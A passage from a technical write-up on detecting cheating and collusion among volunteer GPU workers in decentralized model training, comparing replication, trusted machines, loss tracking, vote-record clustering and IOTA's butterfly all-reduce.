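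A pool can also shrink during the run, as volunteers leave or the trainer bans them. The operator can merge stages or move replicas in response, but should do so before the pool is too small to provide a second output from an honest volunteer. If a stage has only one or two volunteers left, the operator may have to supply a machine.

One person can also register many identities, in what is called a Sybil attack. A replica needs a GPU to do its share of the work, but not to return made-up numbers. An attacker could therefore run several identities on one machine and, to appear honest, compute the output once and send it under every name. A rule that compared replicas must have different owners does not help if the attacker has registered each under a different account. Requiring a deposit that each account loses if it is caught cheating would make these accounts more expensive.

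Routing by speed makes false identities more effective, because an accomplice can respond quickly by copying a false output instead of computing its own. Suppose the two colluders in the running example answer four times as fast as the other replicas. If the trainer chooses the second replica with probability proportional to speed, each colluder will check 40% of the other's outputs, compared with 14% if all replicas are equally likely to be chosen. A trainer should therefore choose second replicas without regard to speed, even if it routes ordinary work to the fastest machines.

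### Trusted machines

When colluders can return matching false outputs, the operator needs evidence from outside the replicas being compared. The most direct source is a machine the operator controls.

Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage, mainly to start training in a controlled way and to keep it running when volunteers leave. These workers could also serve as second replicas. Suppose one of the eight replicas in each pool is trusted and only checks the other seven. If replicas repeat their forward pass and a check covers both passes in one later request, each check takes half as long as ordinary training. A trusted replica as fast as the volunteers can then check two out of every seven micro-batches.

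Each false output then has a 29% chance of exposing its sender, even if all seven volunteers collude. On average, 2.5 false outputs pass before the first mismatch. No vote is needed after a mismatch, because the trusted output is correct if the replicas' weights and input are the same.

In the running example, this takes 14 machines, one for each exposed stage. The machines would cost about $17 an hour at the cloud price Dolatabadi and colleagues quote for training a 4-billion-parameter model. The operator can instead check only 5% of outputs, which takes about 18% of each trusted replica's time and leaves the rest for training. On average, 19 false outputs would then pass before a mismatch, compared with 22 when volunteers do the checking. More importantly, the average with trusted replicas doesn't depend on how many volunteers collude.

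An operator with fewer trusted machines can combine them with ordinary duplication. The trusted machines must then recompute some outputs on which the volunteers agreed, as well as disputed ones. Suppose the trainer compares two replicas at every exposed stage, in both passes, and queries both at the same time. In one pair in 28, both replicas are dishonest, so colluders can pass an average of 128 false outputs per update without a mismatch. If a trusted machine checks a random 1% of the comparisons, or about 36 per update, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one false output. Each discovery exposes both colluders, since both returned the same false table.

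The trusted machine needs the stage's current weights to make these checks. The weights may already be corrupted, whether it copies them from a volunteer or gets them from the pool's all-reduce, and its checks will not detect this.

The loss is another source of evidence, because volunteers at the intermediate stages cannot change it by voting. Quinque and colleagues propose recording each sample's route and loss, then averaging the losses for each miner. Miners that return false activations should have unusually high averages. In a toy simulation with five layers of five miners, dishonest miners increased the average loss by 10% and stood out clearly.

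This method needs no duplicate work, and it could reveal two colluders who always agree. However, it assumes that miners at different layers do not coordinate. If every replica of one stage falsifies its outputs equally often, all samples are affected equally and none of these replicas stands out. The method also misses attacks that leave the loss unchanged. Quinque and colleagues left it out of their first release.

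### Finding colluders from their votes

An operator without trusted GPUs can look for colluders in the record of past votes. Staab and Engel count how often each pair of machines ends up in the same group, either both with the majority or both against it. If two machines were together in $c_1$ votes and on opposite sides in $c_2$, their estimated rate of agreement is

$$\hat p = \frac{c_1+1}{c_1+c_2+2}.$$

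A clustering program then divides the machines into groups with high agreement. Staab and Engel treat the largest group as honest and all others as suspects.

The method works because colluders cannot make honest machines disagree with each other. The honest machines are always in the same group, which is the majority when the colluders lose a vote and the minority when they win. A colluder can join that group only by returning the correct output.

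In the running example, the hardest case is when the two colluders lie only in three-way votes that include them both. When an honest replica and a colluder share a vote, the third replica is the other colluder one time in six, so the honest replica and the colluder agree in 83% of their shared votes. Two honest replicas always agree. With 256 votes per stage in each update, any given pair meets about 27 times, so each colluder disagrees with each honest replica four or five times per update. Unless rounding causes many false mismatches, the split would be visible in the record after one update. By then the colluders would have won about 27 votes at that stage, so the trainer should hold back the update until it has examined the record.

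Votes with only two copies cannot provide this evidence, because when both machines collude, there is no other result to contradict theirs. Silaghi and colleagues argue that each task on a desktop grid needs at least three voters. They first identify machines that returned bad results without colluding, then look for machines that won disputed votes against the remaining machines. In simulations, this worked well when most machines were honest.

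*A Maximum Independent Set Approach for Collusion Detection in Voting Pools* treats collusion detection as a graph problem. In a graph that links every two replicas that have disagreed, honest replicas have no links to each other, so the largest set of replicas with no links between them is probably the honest group. The paper also considers attackers who return under new identities, which makes them harder to find because each new identity starts without a voting record.

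Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, in *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, use past agreement between machines to decide whether to accept a result. They consider groups of machines that sometimes return the same false result and sometimes behave honestly. They also include accidental collusion, which can happen when many copies of the software share a bug. Their system estimates the probability that any given set of machines would return the same false result. The server gives a job to one machine at a time until confidence in one of the results is high enough. This makes it harder for colluders to find out that they have received the same job.

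In simulations based on records of real desktop grids, they accepted fewer wrong results than BOINC's standard replication and usually needed fewer copies. But their typical confidence threshold of 95% is too low for a pipeline, because if each of a micro-batch's 28 votes is right 95% of the time, all 28 are right only 24% of the time.

Canon and colleagues assume that the honest group is larger than any single group of colluders, but not that it includes more than half of all machines. *Reputation-Based Collusion Detection with Majority of Colluders* (Hur, Guo and colleagues, 2016) covers the case in which colluders are the majority. If that majority lies in every vote, the voting record looks the same as if the majority were honest and the minority lied. An operator would need a trusted result or other outside information to tell the two cases apart.

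### Redundant weight averaging in IOTA

Colluders can also interfere when a pool averages its weights. In IOTA, miners do this averaging themselves, and Quinque and colleagues added duplicate work to detect cheating. Their method, which they call butterfly all-reduce, works as follows for a layer with $N$ miners:

1. Each miner divides its weights into $N(N-1)/2$ parts, called shards, and uploads them.
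2. The orchestrator assigns each shard to a different pair of miners, in random order.
3. Both miners in a pair download that shard from everyone, average the copies and upload the result.
4. The system compares the two averages, and all miners download the merged weights.

Each pair of miners shares exactly one shard. Quinque and colleagues show the comparisons for 50 miners as a grid, in which the 10 deceptive miners stand out because they disagree with their partners. The duplication increases the data each miner transfers by about a third, from roughly three times the size of its weights to four times.

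It also protects against miners that fail. A shard is lost only if both miners assigned to it fail, so with $k$ failures the share of weights lost is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

(Quinque and colleagues give an expression equal to this for the share of valid weights, but in their graph and discussion they treat it as the share lost.) If five of 50 miners fail, less than 1% of the weights are lost.

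Two colluding miners can compare their lists of shards, find the one they have in common, and return the same false average for it, which will pass the comparison. Quinque and colleagues argue that the method prevents collusion because miners know only their own shards, not the full list of assignments, but colluders need only their own lists to find a shared shard. A pool of eight has 28 shards, one for each pair of miners, so two colluders control one shard, or 3.6% of the stage's weights. Three colluders control 10.7%. The figures are the same for a comparison between two randomly chosen replicas, since both count the pairs made up entirely of colluders.

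The damage can last longer here, because a false average becomes part of the weights that every miner downloads. A trusted machine could rerun a random sample of the averages, which requires bandwidth but no GPU.

The comparison checks only whether miners averaged the uploaded weights correctly. It does not check the activations and activation gradients they sent during training, or whether each miner's uploaded weights came from honest training. If a miner uploads false weights, two honest partners will both include them in their averages, and their results will still match.
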